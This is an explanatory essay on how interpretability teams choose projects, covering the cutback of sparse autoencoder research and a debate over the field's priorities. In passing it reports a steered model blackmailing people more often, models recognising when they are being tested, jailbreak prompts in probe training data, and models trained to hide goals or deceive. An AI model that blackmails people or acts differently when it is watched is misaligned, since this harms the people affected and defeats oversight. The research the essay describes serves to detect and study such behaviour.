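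They kept this aim throughout, but several methods failed, including removing the unwanted concept from the gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the weights. They eventually succeeded by removing directions associated with the concept from the model's activations. This could prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

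A stable task made it easy to discard methods, since each one either stopped the model from learning the cue or didn't. But the two researchers also changed the datasets. This can be sensible, because the first dataset may be a poor test, but researchers risk changing the test until their method passes. A final check on a dataset they hadn't used would reduce that risk.

#### A task found at the end

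Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They started without a task and compared a reasoning model with its base model. At each point in the reasoning model's text, they measured how much the two models' predictions for the next word differed. The measurement was simple, and the largest differences were concentrated at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work.

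They then gave the base model the text up to and including "Wait" and let it continue. It was fairly good at checking the work, which suggested that it could already backtrack but could not identify when to do so. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only determined when to backtrack. They used a steering vector to trigger the backtracking. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

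Each experiment followed from something odd in the previous one, and no one could have specified the hybrid at the start. Its performance was also a demanding test of the hypothesis, which could easily have been wrong. A task chosen at the end can show that an insight is true, but it provides little evidence about whether exploring was a better use of the time than something else.

While using sparse autoencoders to study why models make up facts, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando found features that seemed to show whether a model recognised a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent facts about things it didn't know, or claim not to know the answers to simple questions. That effect alone would have been weak evidence, since many arbitrary vectors might change whether a model answers. The team finds it convincing because the search that produced the features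 had nothing to do with refusals.

### Exploring first at Anthropic

The DeepMind team also uses Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a worked example of a focused project, with a North Star, a proxy task and a simple method. But according to the same post, the project began without that structure, when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The steered model blackmailed people more often.

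The vector came from the difference in activations between a single pair of contrasting prompts. Nanda describes this in his talk as one of several "incredibly stupid methods". Sparse autoencoders did no better, though the field had spent far more effort on them. Using the vector raised measured misalignment from 0% to about 8%.

The 8% figure would have made a bad target, because a team could have raised it simply by finding a vector that made the model behave badly. The researchers could safely try to improve how well a vector suppressed the model's recognition of tests, but this wasn't enough to guide the project. Several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading to blackmail, so the team had to keep exploring to understand the difference. The DeepMind team says the 8% could also have arisen because the vector itself contained some concept related to misalignment.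 It doubts this but thinks researchers should check. The figure is therefore better as evidence that the original 0% was misleading than as a measure of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Lindsey's team generally starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries steering, probes and other tools until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful before that, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

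One project from his group began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. Christina Lu led it through MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. The team explored for a month or two without a clear goal, then found that the activations varied mainly along a direction that seemed to correspond to the Assistant character. The team could then run tests with clear outcomes, such as whether holding the model to that direction made it harder to manipulate without making it less capable. Two weeks and one two-week extension might not have been enough to reach that point, and the DeepMind team concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if it had needed proxy tasks from the beginning.

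#### Why the two teams differ

The DeepMind team gives two reasons why Lindsey's team can relax its rules. One is that Anthropic's researchers are among the first to look inside new frontier models and have private data such as training transcripts, so whatever they examine is quite likely to contain something new. The other is that they have excellent research taste.

The argument about access fits the theory of pilot experiments well. A team that usually finds something has less to gain from early tests and more to lose by stopping too soon. Taste is a weaker explanation because outsiders judge a team's taste largely by its successes. They would need other evidence of taste before using it to explain those successes.

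In *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey*, an April 2026 interview with his father, Lindsey (2026) said his team studies traits that resemble personality and emotion, along with models' awareness of their situation. He trained in computational neuroscience, where researchers can record only some of an animal's neurons for a limited time and have to persuade the animal to do the task. With a language model, he can record everything and repeat a task as often as he likes. This makes undirected experiments much easier to run, which is another reason to explore freely.

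He also described work where the company's needs determine the questions. Before Anthropic releases a model, his group examines its internals during tests and training for signs of worrying reasoning that don't appear in its output. The release gives the team a subject and a deadline, even though it prefers to explore. The Anthropic team's shift towards near-term safety work also brings its choice of problems closer to DeepMind's, although the two teams may still approach them differently.

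#### Priorities that took longer

Anthropic's older research notes record some choices before anyone knew how they would turn out. In January 2024, five members of its interpretability team announced in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the team publishes its work, that they would focus on three areas over the coming months. They gave as reasons the team's growth and its recent results from dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.

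One priority was attention superposition, the idea that a model might spread a single function across several attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Olah had suspected this since early 2023. The following year, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported in *Progress on Attention* that they had tried several ideas since the announcement, and asked readers to treat their results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting. Work planned for the coming months had taken more than a year, which suggests that even experienced researchers find it hard to predict how long a line of research will take.

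Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that the team took up attribution graphs, which trace the features inside a model that led to one particular output, mainly to avoid interference weights. These connections arise because a network packs many features into the same space, and they can make unrelated features look linked. The researchers now consider them a central obstacle to moving from single examples to a general account of the model.

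Steinhardt would have advised investigating that obstacle early, since it could make the larger goal impossible. But his advice assumes that the easier parts are worthless if the hard part fails. Attribution graphs can explain individual outputs even if nobody solves the general problem, so it was reasonable to start with them.

### Criteria from teaching, and scores out of ten

David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University teaches students how to choose a project. Its course puts machine-learning students in teams with PhD students from other fields. The lab's *Finding a Good Research Question* takes its criteria from a textbook on clinical research: a question should be feasible, interesting, novel, ethical and relevant.

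The guidance on feasibility is a sequence of tests. Students first check that they can reliably get a leading model to show the behaviour. Then they find the smallest open model that also shows it, because they will spend many hours studying its activations. Finally, they run some probes and patching experiments to look for internal structure. This order makes sense because the first test needs only a few prompts and can end a project at once.

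The Bau Lab puts a lot of weight on the first few hours of looking inside the model. It expects clear early structure to lead to results and warns that a project where everything looks like noise may never converge. It also notes that an early failure can come from the wrong tools or the wrong hypothesis. A test this short will probably miss many sound ideas, but it may still be worthwhile for a course that lasts a few months.

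Bau's students look for the smallest suitable model, while the DeepMind team distrusts very small ones. The two approaches overlap, since Bau's course requires the behaviour to appear in a leading model first and warns that reviewers will doubt a finding that holds in only one tiny model. For some behaviours, the smallest suitable model is also very large. The steering project, for example, depended on a frontier model that recognised tests unusually well.

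The two groups also value different things. The DeepMind team looks for problems that affect the safety of future AI. The course encourages students to study how models represent legal precedent or biological mechanisms, because few interpretability researchers have studied these topics and people in those fields already rely on AI. No procedure for ranking projects can settle that disagreement. But the course suggests imagining each possible result and asking what would change because of it, and this check works with either set of values.

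#### A slide deck with numbers

Few researchers publish numerical scores for research areas, but an unsigned, undated slide deck called *Mechanistic Interpretability* includes them. Alice Rigg probably made it. Its author recalls building a toy model of attention superposition with Narmeen and another colleague at a 2023 hackathon, and later working with Kunvar. Those details match the author list of *Experiments in Superposition*, by Thaman, Rigg and colleagues, and Rigg's is the only name on that list not otherwise accounted for. The most recent work in the deck is from February 2024, so the deck probably dates from that year.

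The deck scores three areas out of ten:

| Area | Low-hanging fruit left | Author's excitement | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit analysis | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Grokking | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 10 | 6 | 9 |

Circuit analysis means finding the components that produce a particular behaviour. In grokking, a model first memorises its training data and only much later learns a general rule.

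The deck has no formula for combining the scores, and the ranking depends on which formula is used. Multiplying excitement by low-hanging fruit and dividing by difficulty gives 1.0 for circuit analysis, 4.8 for grokking and 6.7 for sparse autoencoders. Dividing excitement by difficulty gives 0.5, 0.8 and 0.67, which puts grokking first. The scores for sparse autoencoders are also odd, because they combine the maximum amount of low-hanging fruit with nearly the maximum difficulty. The author seems to have meant that autoencoders were largely unexplored, since, according to the slides, few people outside Anthropic wanted to invest heavily in them and the easy results took creativity to find.

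The written advice is more useful than the numbers. The author thought researchers had done enough miscellaneous circuit analyses and should now do more only to find counterexamples to general claims. The author also thought anyone working on autoencoders should have a plan beyond training more of them.

Such scores go out of date quickly. By December 2025, Nanda's team thought it was much easier to have a large impact by studying reasoning models than sparse autoencoders, which it had already cut back on. The deck's author may still have been right in 2024, because other researchers could have done the easy work in the meantime. A longer list with dated predictions could show whether the author had good judgment, but three scores with no definition of success are not enough.

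### Successes without a comparison group

All of this evidence is self-reported, and much of it comes from people who want others to adopt their approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* ends with a call to do so. The team labels three of its project histories as stylised, meaning simplified to illustrate a point. This simplification can matter a lot, since the steering project looks planned in one part of the post and like a lucky discovery in another.

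The projects in these accounts are also mostly ones that worked. Suppose a team starts 50 lines of research, of which 10 are sound, and drops any that show no promise within two weeks. If each sound line has a 60% chance of showing promise in that time, the team ends up on average with 6 successes and loses 4 good ideas without knowing it. Every success it can describe will have shown early promise, so the team may conclude that good ideas usually do and that its rule works well, however many slower ideas it dropped.

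Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers by the time he spoke to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, and seven of them had gone on to major AI companies. He attributed his own success mostly to luck and partly to creating opportunities for it. People who work with a well-known mentor may have been unusually promising to begin with, so it is hard to tell from their careers which of his rules helped them.

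Nobody has given similar teams different rules for choosing experiments and compared the results. Comparing DeepMind with Anthropic can't show which rules work better, because the two teams also differ in their models, data and people. The closest thing to such a test comes from Nanda's team, which spent the first half of 2024 improving autoencoders' technical scores and then switched to proxy tasks. Nanda says he learned little in the first period and found the second much more productive. But by then the team also had working autoencoders and months of experience, so it would probably have learned faster anyway.

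A team could collect better evidence without running a trial by recording every line of research it starts, its estimate of each line's chance of success, and when and why it dropped any of them. If another laboratory later got a dropped line to work, the team would discover a false negative it would otherwise have missed.

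## The decision to cut back work on sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders became popular after October 2023, when Anthropic used them to find readable concepts in a small language model. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 working on them, then announced in 2025 that it was giving this work lower priority. The team has left an unusually full record of the work and of its decision to cut back. Other groups have kept testing the method, so there is now some evidence on whether the team should have cut back sooner or not at all.

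### How Anthropic arrived at the method

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Neurons like this, with several unrelated meanings, led researchers to use learned dictionaries. One possible cause of the mixing is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work if only a few of the concepts are present at a time.

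Anthropic's researchers had earlier described three strategies for dealing with superposition. They could train models that don't have it, use dictionary learning to extract a long list of directions from an ordinary model, or combine the two. Bricken and colleagues write that they explored all three.

Anthropic's interpretability team spent a lot of time trying to build models without superposition before giving up on them. It trained models in which very few neurons, sometimes only one, could be active at once, but individual neurons still had several meanings. To see why, suppose a model sees four equally common kinds of input, each followed by a different word, and has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model predicts that word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron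 fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. This argument applies to any model that learns by predicting the next word in the usual way, so it counts against the whole approach for such models.

The standard dictionary learning methods had a different problem, which the researchers call "significant issues with overfitting." They tried several classic algorithms, then chose the sparse autoencoder, a simpler and weaker form of dictionary learning that could handle very large datasets. They trained theirs on 8 billion activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover information that the model could not use. An autoencoder is built much like one of the model's own layers, so it should be about as good as the model at reading the activations.

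These were sensible reasons to expect the method to work, but the researchers still had to check that it did. Their model had one layer with 512 neurons, and they mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 entries. One entry responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text that activated the entry. No single neuron did the same job. Removing the entry made the model worse at predicting Arabic, and a nearly identical entry appeared in a second model trained from a different random start. The researchers chose examples like this because they were easy to check. The examples were convincing evidence that an autoencoder can find real concepts, but they didn't show how many it misses or whether finding them helps with anything else.

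### What the 2024 scores measured

Bricken and colleagues already had trouble telling whether an autoencoder was working. They looked for a single score and found none satisfactory, so they read features by hand, checked how often each one fired, measured the reconstruction error, and used toy models for which they knew the right answer.

In 2024, much of the research on new designs concentrated on the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Sparsity is the average number of entries in use at a time. One common way to measure reconstruction is to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's approximation and see how much worse the model becomes at predicting text:

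loss recovered = (*L*₀ − *L*ₐ) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

*L* is the model's normal loss, *L*ₐ is its loss with the approximation, and *L*₀ is its loss when researchers set the activations to zero.

Conmy and Nanda, in *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, give figures for an autoencoder trained on the small model GPT-2 XL. The normal loss was 2.88, the autoencoder's approximation of the activations raised it to 3.06, and zeroing the activations raised it above 10. The loss recovered was therefore about 97.5%, even though an increase of 0.18 means that the model's typical probability for the correct next word fell by about 16%. The score is high mainly because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much. If zeroing had raised it only to 5, the same autoencoder would have scored 91.5%.

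Researchers could reliably improve sparse autoencoders' reconstruction scores. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, list seven new designs or training methods that appeared between April and December 2024, two of them led by DeepMind's Senthooran Rajamanoharan. But nobody knew how much a given improvement mattered. A perfect reconstruction from a few readable entries would have been a great success, but no one expected one. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team asks what a lower but still substantial error means, and how low it would have to be before the dictionary was useful. Without an answer, the team couldn't use changes in the score to decide whether to continue.

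Kantamneni and colleagues later used the original design and its seven successors, which reflected a year of progress on the trade-off, to detect concepts in text. The newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Interpretability scores had a flaw too. Researchers usually have a language model describe what activates each dictionary entry, check how well the description predicts the entry's activity on new text, and average the results over all entries. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the DeepMind researchers who announced the cutback in 2025, point out that this average can be very high even if nobody could use the dictionary to understand the model. In their hypothetical example, 100,000 entries each detect one pair of words, while a few thousand uninterpretable entries do all the reconstruction. They recommend giving more weight to entries that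 fire often.

### The test on harmful requests

The DeepMind team eventually decided to test autoencoders on a task unrelated to interpretability. The researchers reasoned that if the method was going to help with ambitious goals later, it should already make it possible to do something that was hard without it. They wanted a task that had an objective score, that other people cared about, and on which autoencoders might have an advantage.

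The team chose to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. A request still counted as harmful if the model complied with it. The task was difficult because the detector had to work on jailbreaks that were not in its training data.

An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation vector, so it might learn accidental features of the training data. A sparse probe, which can use only a few dictionary entries, would have less opportunity to do this. Before they had the results, the researchers predicted that the sparse probe would work better on new jailbreaks if its entries stood for ideas such as danger or violence.

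#### The set-up

The training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark with harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. The researchers added four jailbreaks to harmful requests, including a role-play prompt and a string of odd characters found by an automated attack. They also included harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as asking how many words a harmful request contains.

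For the final test, the team used different datasets, two new jailbreaks and two new harmless disguises, such as asking the model to repeat a text in capital letters. The data consisted of 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which differ systematically from the training data. When jailbreaks varied in strength, the team trained on the weaker ones to make the final test harder.

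All the probes read activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, a collection DeepMind released in August 2024. The team scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect probe scores 1.

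#### The results

The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. It scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and 0.999 on the unseen jailbreaks.

The autoencoder probes did worse. A probe that used the single best entry could not fit the training data. With about 20 entries, a probe fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on the validation examples, but it was clearly worse on the unseen jailbreaks, where the team had predicted it would do better.

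The researchers suspected that their test had been unfair to the autoencoders, which had been trained on general text rather than the chat model's conversations. They trained new autoencoders on conversations and fine-tuned the old ones, trying several variations. Both approaches helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the performance gap with the linear probe. These attempts make the result more convincing, because the poor performance of a single version could easily have been due to flaws in that version.

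The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's full reconstruction of the activations, which shows how much relevant information the autoencoder throws away:

| Drop in score when the probe reads the reconstruction | Training | Same kind, new examples | Unseen jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original autoencoder | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned autoencoder | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

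A probe using the autoencoder did almost as well on familiar examples as a probe on the real activations. Its score was 0.048 lower on unseen jailbreaks, meaning that it ranked about 1 pair in 20 wrongly, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the probe on the real activations. A team that had checked only familiar examples would have concluded that the autoencoder kept all the important information.

#### What could explain them

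Smith and colleagues found the result surprisingly hard to interpret. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary might not help. The autoencoder may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some, which better training could fix. Or it may have represented accidental features of the data as clearly as the real ones, so that making the probe sparse did not favor the real ones. The researchers suspect a mixture of these explanations and, in hindsight, are unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should have beaten a linear probe at this task.

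The test was therefore a weaker pilot than it seemed when the team designed it. It showed more clearly that a probe using very little compute could detect harmful requests almost perfectly under these conditions, and the team now expects similar probes to be useful for monitoring frontier models.

#### Finding flaws in the data

Autoencoders did help with one part of the project. In an early version, one of the autoencoder features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers looked at the data and found that the harmless set included questions, while every harmful request was an instruction. They removed this and other differences in format before running the final test.

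The team doubts it would have noticed the accidental cue in the data if it had used only linear probes, unless it had read through the data. Correcting the problem also helped the linear probe, which would otherwise probably have learned the same cue. The final scores therefore understate what the autoencoders contributed to the project.

### Other tests with known concepts

Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe far more widely, on 113 datasets. The tasks included recognising basketball players' names and guessing whether a headline had appeared on a front page. The researchers expected autoencoders to help most when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test examples differed from the training examples.

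"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" tested whether adding autoencoder probes to five standard methods improved performance. For each dataset, the procedure chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. Under normal conditions, it chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding autoencoder probes brought no meaningful gain with scarce or unbalanced data either. In direct comparisons, they also did worse than ordinary probes when data was mislabelled, and usually when the test data was distributed differently from the training data.

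The description of a sparse autoencoder entry can be accurate for all the text anyone has checked and still be wrong about the concept. One entry that seemed to detect the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, it scored 0.64, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can produce a false positive. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a biology task when the probes used every word of a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 60 datasets. The autoencoder probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6% when they could use the whole prompt and the ordinary probe could use only the last word. The rate fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probe also had a good way to use the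 whole prompt.

Other researchers also used autoencoders to find flaws in datasets, as the DeepMind team had. In a collection of human and AI writing, they found that the AI texts ended with a full stop more often. But an ordinary probe revealed the same flaw when they looked at which text activated it most. This weakens the case for autoencoders even on a task they did well, although they may still be more convenient because tools for browsing their features already exist.

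Tests on other tasks were also discouraging. Kantamneni and colleagues report that Farrell, Lau and Conmy found in 2024 that autoencoders were worse than simpler methods at making a model forget knowledge about biological weapons. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a large comparison of steering methods by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues. The model had to answer a question like "where should I visit today?" while bringing in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Fine-tuning and asking for the concept in the prompt both worked better than increasing the matching entry in the autoencoder's dictionary.

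Prompting's win is unsurprising, since developers train models to follow instructions. The comparison is weaker evidence about behaviour that a prompt can't easily control. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests was such a behaviour, and autoencoders did no better at steering it than a simple steering vector. The DeepMind team says that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that autoencoders would make this kind of steering easier.

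### Why the team acted on several failures

Smith and colleagues call their results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". A method can fail because the task doesn't suit it, and researchers can get a success by searching for a task that does.

Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that autoencoders will be broadly useful. It expects a broadly useful method to lose half of such comparisons and any other method to lose 90%. One loss then lowers the chance to 36%. Four independent losses, such as those in the two probe studies, the unlearning study and the steering study, lower it to 9%.

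These four losses were not fully independent, however. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both probing studies, and Conmy worked on both the unlearning study and the harmful-intent test. Both probing studies relied mainly on Gemma Scope autoencoders, and all four tested concepts the researchers had specified in advance. If they count as only two independent losses, the chance falls to 24%. That is still a large change, but it leaves more reason to continue some of the work.

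In a discussion of the announcement, Nanda gave two further reasons for his change of mind. Researchers had found many defects in the dictionaries, such as missing concepts and entries that failed to fire when they should, and the few practical successes seemed contrived or involved discovering something unexpected. He thought that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, it should not have been so hard to find uses for them. His team disagreed about how much weight the harmful-intent test deserved.

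Marks, who had led the hidden-goal experiment, objected that the test wasn't really about autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better, because classifiers would also have to generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He added that when a plain classifier beats an interpretability method, researchers should usually become less optimistic about interpretability as a whole. Conmy replied that he had become less optimistic, and had moved to other work on model internals and to evaluations.

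This disagreement affects what a team should do next. If autoencoders are the problem, the team should try other interpretability methods. If the tasks don't need interpretability, a better autoencoder won't help, and the team should look for different tasks. Nanda agreed that the choice of tasks could have been much better and asked for suggestions.

The team stopped giving priority to research on improving sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool. It planned to work instead on comparing models before and after training, on models trained to deceive, and on models that reason at length. It said it might return to this research if it found a particularly important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the method's main defects. It found Matryoshka autoencoders encouraging because this small change in training seemed to reduce some of those defects. It recommended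 that people who continued the research study why autoencoders fail on practical tasks, or find ways to train them with much less compute, instead of trying to raise reconstruction scores.

These conditions are useful but vague. The team did not say how much progress would count as significant, so two members could disagree about whether a new result justifies returning to sparse autoencoders.

### Evidence since the decision

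Experiments on artificial data by Korznikov and colleagues support the team's doubts about reconstruction scores. Three of the four designs reproduced about 71% of the variance but found only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and these were almost entirely the most common ones. Dictionaries like these would miss the rare concepts that a safety researcher might most want to discover.

The results varied greatly by design, though. The fourth design, TopK, allows only a fixed number of entries to be active on each input. It found 43% of the directions in that test and 99.9% in an easier one where every direction was equally common. BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active entries, found 3 of the 3,200 directions in the easier test. This large difference between designs, which did not show up in reconstruction scores, suggests that some of the failures are fixable.

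Partly random autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones on standard benchmarks. In one version, each dictionary direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Such a direction can still have a similarity of about 0.6 with some quite different, meaningful direction, so the baseline could learn a good deal. The comparisons therefore support Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that high benchmark scores don't establish that a dictionary is right, but they don't show that trained autoencoders learn nothing.

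Some of the defects may come from sparsity itself. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) includes a mathematical argument that sparsity suppresses complex variation within a model's reasoning. An entry that seems to track reasoning may also respond only to words that often accompany reasoning, so the paper tests such entries by inserting particular words into text. If the mathematical argument applies to real models, better training alone won't make autoencoders good at describing reasoning.

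#### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues think the good and bad results are consistent. Autoencoders failed in tests where researchers began with a concept and tried to detect, add or remove it, but succeeded where researchers didn't know which concept they were looking for. For example, researchers have used autoencoders to find what predicts whether people will click on a headline, and which concepts a model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

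If a researcher can collect examples of a concept, a linear probe can be trained directly on them, with access to all the information in the activations. An autoencoder's reconstruction of those activations can't contain more information than the original. But to train a probe, the researcher must already have a concept in mind. The DeepMind team had reached much the same view, and describes autoencoders as powerful for discovery but usually worse than a purpose-built dataset once researchers know what they want to study.

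This distinction explains the results well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing most of them. They also focus on two successful projects, which don't show that autoencoders are the best tool for discovery. For example, an ordinary probe could find the previously unknown flaws in Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets. In Marks's hidden-goal experiment, searching the training data was a good alternative to using autoencoders.

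Marks thinks discovery accounts for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value. He sees more value in cases where researchers know what they are worried about but can't collect data that isolates it. For instance, it may be hard to separate a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its user wants to hear. His team had used autoencoders to remove gender cues from a classifier that guessed people's professions, without any examples labelled by gender. It later turned out that deleting gendered words also worked well, so he became less confident that autoencoders would succeed in harder cases.

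#### Tools that already exist

Training a set of autoencoders is expensive, but using them afterwards takes little work. This helps explain how a method can be a poor research priority and still a useful tool. By May 2026, Google DeepMind had also released Gemma Scope 2, a successor to the collection used in the harmful-intent test, and presented it as a way to help safety researchers understand complex model behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cited the Gemma Scope 2 technical paper that month.

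Model audits use autoencoders in a similar way. *AuditBench* (2026) tests how well an AI agent can find hidden behaviours in other models when given different sets of tools. In one version, the agent also receives a list of active dictionary entries from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. To make the list, the researchers run the Llama model on 50 prompts, apply autoencoders that Goodfire had already trained, and keep the 50 strongest entries at each position. Another model then discards entries about grammar and other low-level features, along with positions whose entries don't form a coherent group.

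Peng and colleagues recommend this type of use, in which the agent doesn't know in advance what is wrong with the model. But the amount of filtering shows how far a raw dictionary is from a readable account of what a model is doing.

### Whether an earlier test was feasible

The DeepMind team says it made "significant tactical errors" and could have progressed much faster by testing autoencoders on practical tasks from the start. It could not have run the harmful-intent test much earlier, because Gemma Scope did not exist until August 2024. But it could have run simpler tests, and had already run one.

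In that early project, Conmy and Nanda tried to make GPT-2 XL write angrily or about weddings. They compared dictionary entries with existing steering vectors by measuring how often the target words appeared and how much the steering damaged the model's predictions. For anger, a single entry worked better than the existing vector. For weddings, the entries that looked most relevant worked much worse than the existing vector, and the full reconstruction of that vector worked slightly worse. But removing two irrelevant entries from the existing vector improved it.

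This test had an objective score and a real baseline, so the team had the right idea early on, but it covered only two concepts, which was too few. Even if autoencoders beat the existing method for only one concept in ten, a test of two concepts would produce at least one win 19% of the time. Testing thirty concepts would have given a much better estimate for little extra work. The researchers reasonably described their results as tentative and planned to continue, but according to Nanda, his team spent the first half of 2024 mostly on improving scores.

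Teams could also have tested autoencoders early on artificial data. Bricken and colleagues were already using toy models in 2023. According to Korznikov and colleagues, most such tests had only about twice as many directions as dimensions, while real autoencoders often have at least 32 times as many entries as dimensions. Anyone could have run a harder version with very little computing. Since TopK did so much better than its rivals, the results would probably have led teams to switch to better designs sooner, rather than to stop sooner.

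An early failure on a practical task would also have been less convincing than the later ones. Most of the entries in the GPT-2 XL autoencoder never fired, so the team could reasonably have blamed a poor result on that autoencoder. By 2025 the team had much better autoencoders, had tried several ways of adapting them, and could compare its results with those of other groups.

The delay probably set the team back between a few months and a year. It lost a few months if early failures would only have changed how it designed autoencoders, and a year if a wider test in spring 2024 would have led to the same decision it made in spring 2025. Not all of that time was wasted, because the work also produced Gemma Scope, which both the team's own test and Kantamneni and colleagues' test depended on. The field as a whole may have lost more time. Smith and colleagues suspect that researchers elsewhere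 had also invested too much in autoencoders, and better reconstruction scores gave all of them the same misleading sign of progress.

### Whether stopping could prove a mistake

Many other groups are still working on sparse autoencoders, so DeepMind's team may eventually find out whether it was wrong to cut back. Their work also limits the harm from a mistake, since DeepMind can adopt improvements that others discover.

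Some newer results are more favorable to autoencoders, even with known concepts. Peng and colleagues cite progress on steering and on removing concepts from models, and note that autoencoders can look better when researchers consider cost. The DeepMind team itself mentions work by Nguyen and colleagues in which autoencoders seemed better than other methods at detecting personal information, although they did worse on English-only data. These results are exceptions so far, and the team expected some when it made its decision.

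The case for cutting back work on reconstruction scores looks stronger now than it did in 2025, because Korznikov and colleagues have shown directly that a bad dictionary can get a good score. The team didn't argue against using autoencoders for discovery, and that argument was never strong. The decision would look like a mistake if a dictionary repeatedly helped auditors find serious flaws that they missed with prompting, probes and searches of the training data, given the same time and computing, but almost none of the tests that led to the cutback measured this.

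## The dispute over how the field should divide its effort

Google DeepMind's decision on sparse autoencoders concerned one method and one team. In December 2025 the team argued more broadly that interpretability researchers elsewhere should also put less effort into understanding whole networks and more into safety problems where they can measure progress. Leo Gao, David Bau and Jacob Steinhardt published replies within three weeks. They were arguing about how the field should divide its people, which is a different problem from finding the best line of research.

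### The case for measurable tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the marginal researcher, meaning the next person who decides what to work on, is more likely to have an impact by working on safety-relevant tasks with modern models. The team doesn't want everyone to do so. It describes ambitious reverse engineering as one bet among several and can't rule out that this bet would pay off with more time and investment.

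The team is pessimistic for several reasons. When researchers disable one component of a network, others often compensate, so the result is misleading about what the component did. Learned dictionaries leave errors that show no sign of going away. Researchers can train models to be easier to interpret, but the team sees no evidence that the methods for doing so will become cheap enough for frontier models. The team thinks the field has succeeded by finding the most prominent structure in a model, but has made little progress on the many messy rules that also affect its performance.

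The team also believes that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, and that research moves faster with feedback on each step. It would give the same advice if AGI were 20 years away.

### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the aim of fully understanding how networks work. Gao works at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion.

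In one argument, Gao compares two ways of finding a bug in a program. A programmer can print a few values at a time, which gives a little information with each run and can mislead her. She can also use a debugger to inspect the program as it runs, which may reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects the equivalent of a debugger for neural networks to matter most when a model's behaviour can't settle a question, such as whether the model is secretly working against its developers.

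Gao also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better idea of which changes would break it. If they know only that it works, it may fail without warning.

Gao also disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can test an explanation by replacing a model's activations with ones the explanation predicts and checking whether the model performs as well as before. They can also disable everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour remains. In 2022, researchers explained how a model picks the right name to complete a sentence like the one about Mary and John. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and it left out a large part of the network. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with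 about half a dozen channels and neurons, and its circuits pass a slightly stricter test.

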